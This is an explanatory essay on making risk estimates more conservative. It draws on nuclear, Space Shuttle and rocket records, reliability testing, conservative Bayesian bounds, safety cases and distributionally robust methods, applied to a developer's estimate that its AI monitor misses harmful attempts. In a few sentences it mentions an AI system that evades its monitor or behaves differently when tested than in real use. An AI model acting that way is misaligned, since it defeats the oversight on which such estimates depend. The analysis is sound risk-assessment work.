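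Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the 1975 estimate with the worldwide record. Three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) had melted reactor cores in about 15,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the 1975 estimate. They attribute only Fukushima to a kind of risk that the 1975 study had covered. At Three Mile Island the control room's instruments were inadequate for diagnosing the problem, and at Chernobyl operators took harmful actions that risk analysts of the time did not model.

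Three accidents are too few to measure the rate precisely. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, there would be a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The observed rate is within the study's factor-of-five error bounds, so it doesn't prove that Lewis and colleagues were right about those bounds. But it is strong evidence against a risk 12 times lower than the study's, which would make even one core melt unlikely.

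The ratio also depends on how accidents are counted. The 1975 study covered US water-cooled designs, and Chernobyl was a different Soviet design. Without Chernobyl, the observed rate is a little under three times the estimate. With Chernobyl included and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima counted separately, it is nearly seven times the estimate. Benjamin and colleagues suggest a factor of up to ten for the early years, because the first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years. But a count that stops soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate.

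Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* quotes a Ukrainian minister who put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years" two months before Chernobyl. If the minister meant the odds for each reactor, a fleet of 400 would still have a meltdown about once every 25 years. One accident soon after such a statement is weak evidence about the rate, as one severe incident would be in the 1-in-10,000 case.

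### The Space Shuttle

Before the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, compared these figures with the record of solid-fuel rockets in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000.

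*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model and the lessons of 30 years of flights to reconstruct the risk at each stage. It put the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight and, according to collectSPACE, 1 in 10 per flight for the 16 flights that ended with *Challenger*. If that is right, the managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 10,000 and the engineers' by a factor of about ten.

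The comparison with the managers is fair, because at a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of a loss in the first 25 flights would have been only 1 in 4,000. The comparison with the engineers is less secure, because at 1 in 100 that chance was 22%, and the Shuttle's two losses in 135 flights are close to the number expected at that rate. The claim that the engineers were wrong by a factor of ten therefore depends more on NASA's reconstruction than on the number of accidents. Hamlin acknowledges that the risks are easier to see in hindsight.

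The shuttle's risk also changed over time, so engineers had no single rate to estimate. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%, and that a later change in how NASA applied foam to the fuel tank raised it by about 80%. To separate bad analysis from missing knowledge, they removed from their model what NASA had learned from its two accidents. They found that just before *Challenger*, the total risk was about five times what a detailed assessment could have found at the time.

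They found similar gaps in other rockets, which had failed often enough to give better statistics. The initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. For Delta, which used parts already proven on an earlier rocket, there was almost no gap. Based on these records, they suggest adding a margin for unknown risks to the calculated risk. For an unhurried project using familiar technology, the margin is about equal to the calculated risk. For new technology developed under significant time pressure, when cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, it is about four times the calculated risk, and up to nine times in extreme cases.

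An AI developer racing its competitors would belong in one of the last two groups. Adding the fourfold margin would raise its estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, and adding the ninefold one would raise it to 1 in 1,000. The same margins would raise the researcher's 10% to 50% and 100%, so the rule can't be used on moderate probabilities. Even for small probabilities, the rule is based mostly on rockets, whose makers could find and fix the cause after each failure.

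### Forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI have a much shorter record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that had known answers by mid-2025. AI did better than most participants expected on four well-known tests. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results.

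| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the specialists' about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If one burst of progress could produce them all, the combined chance could be as high as the chance of the least likely result, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the specialists. A well-calibrated group would sometimes be surprised by that much. The four results are therefore good evidence that forecasters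 underestimated AI progress in these years, but they can't establish how often such forecasts are wrong.

The same forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Adjusting those forecasts on the assumption that forecasters underestimate technological change would have made them less accurate.

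Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-run risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and a good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone can foresee a catastrophe.

The surprises can still affect an estimate indirectly, because anyone who now thinks rapid AI progress is more likely should give more weight to the higher risk that the LEAP experts assigned to that scenario. This correction assumes that the experts are right about how dangerous rapid progress would be, which none of the 38 questions tested.

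### Widening an interval

Shlyakhter proposed a way to apply a track record to a new estimate. The analyst collects old estimates whose true values are now known, divides each error by its stated sigma, and finds the curve that best fits the results. Shlyakhter's curves have one setting, u, for how uncertain the sigmas themselves are. When u is at least 1, the chance of an error larger than x sigma, for x of 3 or more, is roughly

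e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)).

When u is zero, the curve is normal and a 95% interval extends 1.96 sigma each way. Physical measurements fit a u of about 1, so the interval has to extend 3.8 sigma each way. Population and energy forecasts fit a u of about 3, which widens it to about 8.1 sigma each way.

Suppose the developer and the researcher each state a 95% range that runs from a fifth of their odds to five times their odds. (Working with odds keeps the probabilities below 100%.) The widened ranges are:

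| | Stated range | Widened with u = 1 | Widened with u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-10,000 case | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 440 | 1 in 7.7 million to 1 in 14 |
| 10% case | 2.2% to 36% | 0.5% to 72% | 0.01% to 99% |

Widening a range also raises the mean of a low estimate, even if the median stays the same. If the developer's median is 1 in 10,000, the mean is about 1 in 7,100 with the stated range and about 1 in 2,000 with u at 1. The researcher's mean rises from 12% to 16%.

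Shlyakhter recommends doing the standard analysis first and reporting the widening of the range separately, so that readers can undo it. A wider range gives less guidance, however. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, describes how physicists disagree over whether to favor safety or precision when they state an uncertainty.

The difference between the last two columns shows that the choice of record matters more than the arithmetic. The developer's best source would be its own past forecasts. Suppose it had given 95% ranges for the rates of 20 kinds of minor incident, and five of the true rates fell outside their ranges. That matches a u of about 1, for which roughly a quarter of outcomes fall outside the stated range. But with only 20 cases, the long-run share of misses could plausibly be from 9% to 49%, and 49% would match a u of about 3. The cases would also have to be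 reasonably independent. If one mistaken assumption caused all five misses, they would be little more evidence than a single miss.

A record is too distant to help when the new estimate could fail in ways that the old ones could not. Minor incidents can show whether the developer's monitoring figures are reliable, but not whether a more capable system would behave differently once it could evade the monitor. No close record exists in the 10% case, because the researcher is estimating the chance of something that has never happened, while physicists measured existing quantities and energy forecasters extended trends with a long history. With u at 3, the researcher's range is 0.01% to 99%, which excludes almost nothing, and there is no evidence that 3 is the right value for forecasts of catastrophe.

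## Bounding a failure rate when the test assumptions are in doubt

A developer without a relevant track record can still test the system itself. Engineers do this with safety equipment that acts only when needed, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They measure its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. For the monitor in the 1-in-10,000 case, each harmful attempt by the AI system is a demand, and each attempt it misses is a failure.

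### What a run without failures shows

If the failure probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 1,000, that chance drops to 1% after about 4,600 trials. A system that passes them all either fails less than once in 1,000 demands or has been very lucky. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, give the count as 4,602 failure-free demands for 99% confidence. (Read as a probability about the system, the 99% also assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the tests.)

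Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. To show with 99% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 attempt in 100, the developer needs about 460 test attempts, and the monitor must catch all of them. To show directly, with the same confidence, that the yearly risk of a severe incident is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 46,000 system-years without one. Ten thousand copies could supply those in under five years, but the developer would probably have replaced the system by then. Some aircraft software is supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, and showing this would take more than 500,000 years of testing on one machine. The researcher in the 10% case can't use this method because there is no trial to repeat.

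The 99% confidence accounts only for luck in a limited number of tests, and it depends on everything else about the testing being right. The tests have to be independent, so that passing one doesn't make passing the next more likely. They have to resemble real use, with each kind of demand as common in testing as in operation. And whoever checks the results has to notice every failure. A developer that tests its monitor on 460 variations of one attack, written by its own staff and graded by another AI model, could violate all of these assumptions.

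### What a small doubt costs

When Britain was licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the software in its main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the new figure, and later testing supported it with high confidence.

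According to Bishop and colleagues, the reasoning at one stage seemed to be that people were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so they could claim 1 in 1,000 and treat it as certain. To find out when this is justified, they considered an expert who is 1 − x confident that the failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts the whole 1 − x on a failure probability of exactly y, and the remaining x on a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

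(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If the expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the bound is 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. To justify treating 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in the same claim. The bound can never be lower than the doubt x, so 99% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in a million would still give a bound of about 1 in 100. The same doubt matters little in the 10% case, where 99% confidence that the risk is at most 10% gives a bound of 10.9%.

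This is the formula for unsound arguments with the risk set to 1 if the argument fails. That assumption is usually too pessimistic, so Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, let the assessor choose a less extreme worst case. For example, suppose an aircraft's makers claim with 99% confidence that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a billion per flight, and that the chance could not exceed 1 in 1,000 even if the claim is wrong. The bound is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed chance. Bishop and colleagues recommend supporting a main claim with weaker fallback claims for the cases where it proves false. Each fallback needs its own evidence, including the 1-in-1,000 limit in this example.

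The bound improves quickly with failure-free operation. The table uses Bishop and colleagues' calculations for a claim of at most 1 failure in 2,000 demands.

| Demands without failure | Bound with 90% initial confidence | Bound with 99% initial confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 |
| 1 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 330 |
| 10 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 1,170 |
| 50 | 1 in 780 | 1 in 1,750 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,860 | 1 in 1,980 |

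One success rules out a system that always fails. After that, the worst case is a system that fails often enough to matter but could plausibly have passed so far. If the developer starts out 99% confident that the yearly probability of a severe incident is at most 1 in 10,000, one year without such an incident lowers the bound from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 380, and ten years lower it to 1 in 2,200. These bounds hold only if the incident-free years satisfy the same assumptions as the tests.

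### Conservative Bayesian inference

The table is an early example of *conservative Bayesian inference*. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which is a full probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it on the test results. Few people can justify a full prior. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the parts of the prior that the evidence supports, such as "90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000". The analyst considers every prior that fits those statements, updates each one on the tests, and reports the least favorable result.

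The bounds in the table never fall below the original 1 in 2,000, however long the system runs. The expert didn't say how far below 1 in 2,000 the rate might be, so in the worst case it is no lower. The expert can remove this limit by assigning some probability to the system having no faults. If the expert assigns 90 of the 99 percentage points of confidence to a faultless system, the bound after 1,000 successful demands is about 1 in 31,000. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to argue that a simple, formally verified system might be faultless than that a complex one has faults but almost never fails. Developers of general-purpose AI usually have to make the second argument.

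In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how much extra testing this caution requires, including when some tests fail. If an assessor treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start, 4,602 successes justify a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will also succeed. They then kept only that prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior with the same three probabilities requires 46,861 successes, about ten times as many. After one failure, the total number of demands required rises to 9,229 with the full prior and 52,320 with only the three probabilities.

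A single failure can make the claim impossible to prove, however many successes follow. This would happen if the middle range extended up to 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The failure rules out a perfect system, and the worst case then puts all the probability in the middle range at its upper end, which is too high to support the claim.

Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after developers fix a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. They also point out that the worst-case prior for one question may not be the worst for another. A bound on the chance of failure at the next demand therefore can't simply be multiplied out to give a cautious estimate of the chance of surviving the next thousand demands.

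### Tests that share a flaw

These results all still assume independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces that assumption with a model in which the chance of failure can depend on whether the previous test failed. In the extreme case, a system either passes every test or fails every test. If it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing every test, it has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, whether there are ten or ten million.

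They found that if the assessor gives even a small probability to such positive correlation, then in the worst case, confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, but later peaks and falls towards zero. A simpler example shows why. Suppose the developer gives a 90% probability that its system fails once in 100,000 demands and the tests are sound, 5% that it fails once in 1,000 and the tests are sound, and 5% that it fails once in 1,000 but nobody notices the failures.

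| Tests without an observed failure | Chance that the system is the good one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 87% |
| 500,000 | 11% |

After 5,000 tests without a failure, the developer can almost rule out the possibility that the system is bad and the tests are sound. But after 500,000, even the good system should have failed about five times, so the best explanation for the clean record is that the tests can't detect failures. Tests that are easier than real use would produce the same pattern.

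Negative correlation, where a failure makes the next test more likely to succeed, had no noticeable effect on confidence after a run of successes. In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that confidence no longer collapses if the system might be perfect, because a perfect system would also produce an endless run of successes. With an initial 70% chance that the system is perfect and 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, worst-case confidence levels off at about 93%. They also found that a few isolated failures can sometimes give more confidence than none, because they show that the tests can reveal failures. A developer can get some of the same reassurance more easily by planting known failures and checking that the graders catch them.

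### Two safeguards with one weakness

Dependence between safeguards can do as much damage as dependence between tests. Take two protection channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, where an accident requires both to fail. If they fail independently, the chance is 1 in a million. But a common-cause failure, such as a design error, a maintenance mistake or a flood, could disable both at once. The *beta-factor* model, which the NRC lists in its risk assessment handbook, assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures also disables the other. If that share is 5%, the chance that both fail is about

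0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000,

which is 50 times the independent figure. Separate failures that happen to coincide add less than 1 in a million. Making both channels ten times more reliable would cut the independent figure a hundredfold, but with the same 5% share it cuts the real one only about tenfold.

The developer's 1 in 10,000 also comes from multiplying a 1-in-100 chance of a harmful attempt by a 1-in-100 chance that the monitor misses it. If 5% of attempts have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, the yearly risk rises to about 1 in 1,700. This could happen if the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, or if the two were trained on the same data. The same correction would raise a researcher's 10% estimate, reached by multiplying two failure probabilities of 32%, to only 11%.

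Building the two channels differently reduces the shared risk, but engineers can't assume that different designs fail independently. In experiments, separate teams writing software for the same task tended to make some of the same mistakes. The 5% is also hard to estimate for AI. Nuclear engineers can count how often pumps or valves have failed together, but an AI developer may never have seen its model and monitor fail at the same time.

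### Different treatments for different doubts

Nuclear regulators use a separate procedure for each kind of uncertainty in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), rather than asking for a single figure that covers them all. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out these procedures. This 2017 revision of NUREG-1855 was still the latest one the NRC listed in August 2026.

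The plant's operator starts with completeness uncertainty. It lists the hazards and details that the assessment leaves out and tries to show that each is too small to matter, first by qualitative argument and then with rough numbers. Anything not ruled out this way needs further treatment. For parameter uncertainty, the operator gives each input a distribution and carries these through the model. The guidance warns about inputs that share one estimate. If the estimated failure rate for a type of valve is too low, it is too low for every such valve in the plant. For model uncertainty, the operator lists the model's assumptions and looks for any that could change whether the result meets the regulator's acceptance guidelines.

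If the result is still not good enough, the operator can refine the analysis, narrow the request, or add safeguards and monitoring. NRC staff then review how the operator handled each kind of uncertainty.

In the 1-in-10,000 case, the developer couldn't leave out the risk of the system being stolen, because the underwriters' figure for it was twice the developer's total stated risk. The theft risk would be small enough to leave out in the 10% case.

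Screening can't catch causes that nobody has listed. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) argues that for a new system the known causes may be a small fraction of the total. The NRC guidance recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action as part of the answer. This is reasonable for failures that give some warning, but it can't help when the first failure is catastrophic.

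### Confidence in an AI safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a case that an AI system won't create unacceptable risks of cyberattack. The claim in this part is that if the AI makes a new kind of attack possible, its developer will detect this and take the AI offline within seven days. That depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within another five, and taking the AI offline within one more.

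Each of these three claims needs evidence and a justification for relying on that evidence, and a further justification connects them to the overall claim, which makes seven parts. If all seven must hold and they are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the seven confidences. A more cautious method adds up the doubts. For 95% confidence overall, the two methods require

0.95^(1/7) = 99.27% and 1 − 0.05/7 = 99.29%

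in each part. Barrett and colleagues think this level would be extremely hard to reach for claims about future events, and a full safety case has many more parts. When they tried illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence, with some doubt about the justifications, multiplying gave 20% and adding the doubts gave zero.

They caution that these results apply to an argument in which every part is necessary and independent. In their example, the same staff and budget might support all three steps, which would make them succeed or fail together. The method also penalizes thoroughness, because splitting a vague step into several careful ones adds places to enter a doubt. An argument with alternative routes to the same conclusion could justify much more confidence, provided the routes don't share a mistake.

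Even 95% confidence that a risk is very small would be weak support, because the conservative bound can't be lower than the remaining 5% doubt. The developer may get a lower bound from a more modest claim that it can support more firmly. With 99.9% confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 1 in 500, compared with about 1 in 100 for 99% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000.

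### From a thousand tests to a million users

An AI company may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then receive billions from users. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that failures nobody saw during development are therefore likely to become prominent after release.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. For each test prompt, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the harmful behavior. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

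For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. The method assumes it will shrink by another sixth with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 4.17 for 10,000 and 3.47 for 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the harmful behavior about once in 3,000 attempts, compared with once in 100,000 for the worst prompt in the tests.

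Jones and colleagues predicted the worst prompt among 90,000 from a sample of 900. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten. The Claude models they used are now out of date, but testing the method doesn't require the newest model.

The forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, the distribution of the most dangerous prompts. Jones and colleagues compared their method with one that fits a log-normal curve to all the test results, so that ordinary prompts determine the forecast for extreme ones. The log-normal method underestimated how dangerous the worst prompt would be 72% of the time, and their own method did so 34% of the time. When forecasting how often prompts would exceed a given danger level, their method was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, and the log-normal method by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. If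 the developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 were too low by a factor of 2,000, the true rate would be 1 in 5.

A line that fits the test results well can still be wrong about the tail. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing it, and the fitted line would then not reflect it. But the phrase has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 prompts from users.

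More recent methods estimate rare failure rates more efficiently. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly move computing effort towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in failure, but the result still applies only to the prompts they sample from. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the 95% bands around extrapolated failure rates leave out uncertainty about whether the trend curves and about the choice of starting points. Treating such a band as the full uncertainty is the same mistake as taking the 99% from 4,602 tests at face value.

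*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen prompts, but its simulated deployment was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and both drew on the same 309 questions and their paraphrases. Jones and colleagues extrapolated further, by up to a factor of a thousand, but also drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt to defenses. A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so the developer can update its forecast with the prompts people actually send.

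## Computing the worst case over a set of models

Of the two forecasting methods that Jones and colleagues compared, one underestimated the danger 34% of the time and the other 72%. If a developer used both and always reported the higher forecast, that forecast would be too low only when both were, which is between 6% and 34% of the time, but it would be too high more often.

*Distributionally robust* methods extend this idea from two models to infinitely many. The analyst starts from a *nominal model*, the one that produced the stated probability. The analyst then defines an *ambiguity set* around it, containing every probability model they are unwilling to rule out. The *worst-case probability* is the highest probability that any model in the set assigns to the bad event.

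Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so later researchers considered all the models within some distance of the nominal one. The answer then depends on how the analyst measures distance and how far the set extends.

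### Contamination

The simplest set comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who assumed in the 1960s that the nominal model is right except for a share e of cases, in which anything can happen. If the nominal probability is p, the true one lies between

(1 − e) × p and (1 − e) × p + e.

With e at 1%, the developer's 1 in 10,000 can rise to about 1 in 99, while the researcher's 10% becomes a range from 9.9% to 10.9%. The formula for the upper limit is the one Bishop and colleagues derived for an expert with a small doubt about a reliability claim.

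Contamination requires no theory of what might go wrong, so it covers thefts, coding errors and causes nobody has thought of. But it allows the bad event to be certain whenever the nominal model fails, which is often too pessimistic.

### Kullback-Leibler distance

Analysts more often use *Kullback-Leibler distance*, also called relative entropy, which measures how easily data would expose the nominal model as wrong. If the nominal probability of an event is p and another model gives it q, the distance is

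D = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

The distance D of model q from model p is zero when the two are equal. If q is true, each observation adds D, on average, to the natural logarithm of the odds favoring q over p. When D is 0.01, it takes about 300 observations on average to favor q by 20 to 1.

A set with a radius of 0.01 contains every q for which D is at most 0.01. The worst case is the largest such q, which a computer can find by trial and error. In the 1-in-10,000 case it is 0.003764, because

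0.003764 × ln(37.64) + 0.996236 × ln(0.996236 / 0.9999) = 0.01366 − 0.00366 = 0.01.

In the 10% case it is 0.14495, because

0.14495 × ln(1.4495) + 0.85505 × ln(0.85505 / 0.9) = 0.05381 − 0.04381 = 0.01.

The developer's worst case is therefore about 0.38%, or 1 in 270, and the researcher's is 14.5%. The same radius multiplies the first estimate by about 38 and the second by only about 1.5. To see why, write k for q / p. When p is small, the equation is approximately

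k × ln(k) − k + 1 = radius / p.

The right-hand side is 100 for the developer and 0.1 for the researcher. Even if severe incidents were 38 times as common as the developer thinks, more than 99.6% of years would pass without one, so the error would be hard to notice. Doubling the researcher's 10% to 20% would need a radius more than four times as large as that 38-fold increase does, and the error would be much easier to detect if anyone could observe repeated cases.

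Claiming a lower probability does little to reduce the worst case. If the developer had claimed 1 in 100 million, 10,000 times lower than its actual claim, the worst case at the same radius would fall only by a factor of four, to about 1 in 1,050.

The choice of distance matters too. The economists Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, list four related measures, scaled so that they agree for very small changes. With a radius of 0.01 they give these worst cases:

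| Measure of distance | 1-in-10,000 case | 10% case |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.15% | 14.2% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.38% | 14.5% |
| Hellinger | 0.65% | 14.6% |
| Burg entropy | 1.05% | 14.8% |

The choice of measure barely changes the researcher's answer, but the developer's answers differ sevenfold. A worst case for a small probability therefore means little unless the developer also names the measure.

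The worst case also depends on whether the set surrounds the model's inputs or its result. If the developer puts a radius of 0.01 around each of its two 1-in-100 inputs instead of around their product, each input can rise to about 2.7%, and the worst case is about 1 in 1,400 instead of 1 in 270. That calculation still assumes that multiplying the inputs is correct, whereas a set around the product also allows for mistakes in the model's structure. For a researcher who multiplied two probabilities of 32%, the worst case is 14.7% with a set around each input and 14.5% with a set around the product.

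Banks face the same problem when they estimate possible losses. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, start from a baseline model of market prices and find the largest error in measured risk that a limited departure from that model could cause. They also warn that optimizing a decision amplifies model error. For instance, a developer that compares ten designs and releases the one with the lowest estimated risk will tend to choose one whose risk it has underestimated.

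### Outcomes that the nominal model rules out

Suppose the developer's model lists the routes to a severe incident but leaves out theft, which gives theft a probability of zero. Every model in a Kullback-Leibler set then also gives theft a probability of zero, because any positive value would make the distance infinite. The total risk can still rise to 0.38%, but the whole increase comes from incidents that the monitor misses. If the developer installed a perfect monitor, the nominal and worst-case probabilities would both fall to zero for any radius, even though theft would still be possible.

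Under some distances, an outcome with zero nominal probability can have a positive worst-case probability. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) calls this *popping*. With a radius of 0.01, the worst-case probability of such an outcome can reach about 0.5% under Hellinger distance and 1% under Burg entropy.

*Wasserstein distance* instead measures how much probability must be moved between outcomes, and how far, to turn one model into another. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels, and the distance between the models is the smallest possible total. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, adopted this approach because two models can produce almost the same data while their Kullback-Leibler distance is infinite. This would happen if an incident always cost exactly $50 million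 under one model and one cent more under the other, even though the Wasserstein distance between them would be only one cent.

To use this method, the developer needs a scale for outcomes, such as the damage from the worst incident of the year. Suppose the nominal model gives a 99% chance of $1 million in damage, a 0.99% chance of $50 million and a 0.01% chance of $100 million, which counts as severe. With a radius of $100,000, the worst case comes from moving probability from $50 million to $100 million, because that is the shortest distance to a severe incident. The radius allows a probability of $100,000/$50 million, or 0.2%, to move, so the worst case is 0.21%, or about 1 in 480. If every year without a severe incident had $1 million in damage, the probability would have to move farther and the worst case would be about 1 in 900. Near misses therefore raise the worst case, which they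 don't do in a Kullback-Leibler set. Probability can also move to theft, provided the developer puts theft on the scale.

In one numerical comparison, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) found that the Wasserstein worst case looked more realistic than the one from Burg entropy. But this advantage depends on having a sensible scale for the distance between outcomes, and the researcher in the 10% case may not have one. If the scale is the number of deaths, a permanent loss of human control that kills nobody is at distance zero from an ordinary century. The researcher could instead treat any two different outcomes as one unit apart. A radius of 0.01 then allows up to one percentage point of probability to move, so in the worst case the 10% rises to 11% and the 1 in 10,000 rises to 1.01%. This avoids inventing a scale, but it treats a near miss as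 no closer to catastrophe than an ordinary century is.

### Choosing the radius

The hardest choice is how large to make the set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that for Wasserstein sets, a radius of zero leaves only the nominal model, while a large enough radius includes, for any given outcome, a model in which that outcome is certain. By choosing the radius, an analyst can therefore get any worst-case probability from the stated one up to 100%.

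One option is to calculate the radius from data. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives a standard formula. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a Kullback-Leibler set that should contain the true probability 95% of the time has a radius of about

1.92 / n,

where n is the number of independent observations. A radius of 0.01 corresponds to about 190 observations.

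The formula works poorly for rare events because it relies on an approximation that is accurate only when the event has occurred many times. Suppose the developer has seen one severe incident in 10,000 system-years. The formula gives a radius of 0.00019 and a worst case of about 1 in 2,800, but an exact 95% interval extends to about 1 in 1,800. If the developer has seen no incidents and uses the observed rate as its nominal model, the nominal probability and the worst case are both zero. In the 10% case there are no observations to count.

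A radius based on data also shrinks as more results arrive, even if they come from the wrong kind of test.

Another way to choose the radius is to measure how wrong similar estimates turned out to be. For each of three estimates from the history of nuclear power and the Space Shuttle, the table gives the Kullback-Leibler distance to the later figure and the result of using that distance as the radius for the two running cases.

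| Earlier estimate | Later figure | Radius | 1-in-10,000 case | 10% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt, 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.00013 | 1 in 3,400 | 10.5% |
| Shuttle loss, engineers' 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.14 | 1 in 33 | 29% |
| Shuttle loss, managers' 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.83 | 1 in 8 | 63% |

The largest radius is more than 6,000 times the smallest. Some of this range comes from the measure, because the same factor of error produces a larger distance when the event is more common. A radius taken from Shuttle flights, with a reconstructed risk of 1 in 10, is therefore a poor guide for an event expected once in 10,000 years.

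The developer is then left to choose the distance by judgment, but few people have any feeling for whether a Kullback-Leibler distance of 0.01 is large. Hansen and Sargent suggest using the link between distance and statistical tests to help decide how cautious to be. The developer could ask, for example, whether it could have missed an error that takes 300 system-years to expose.

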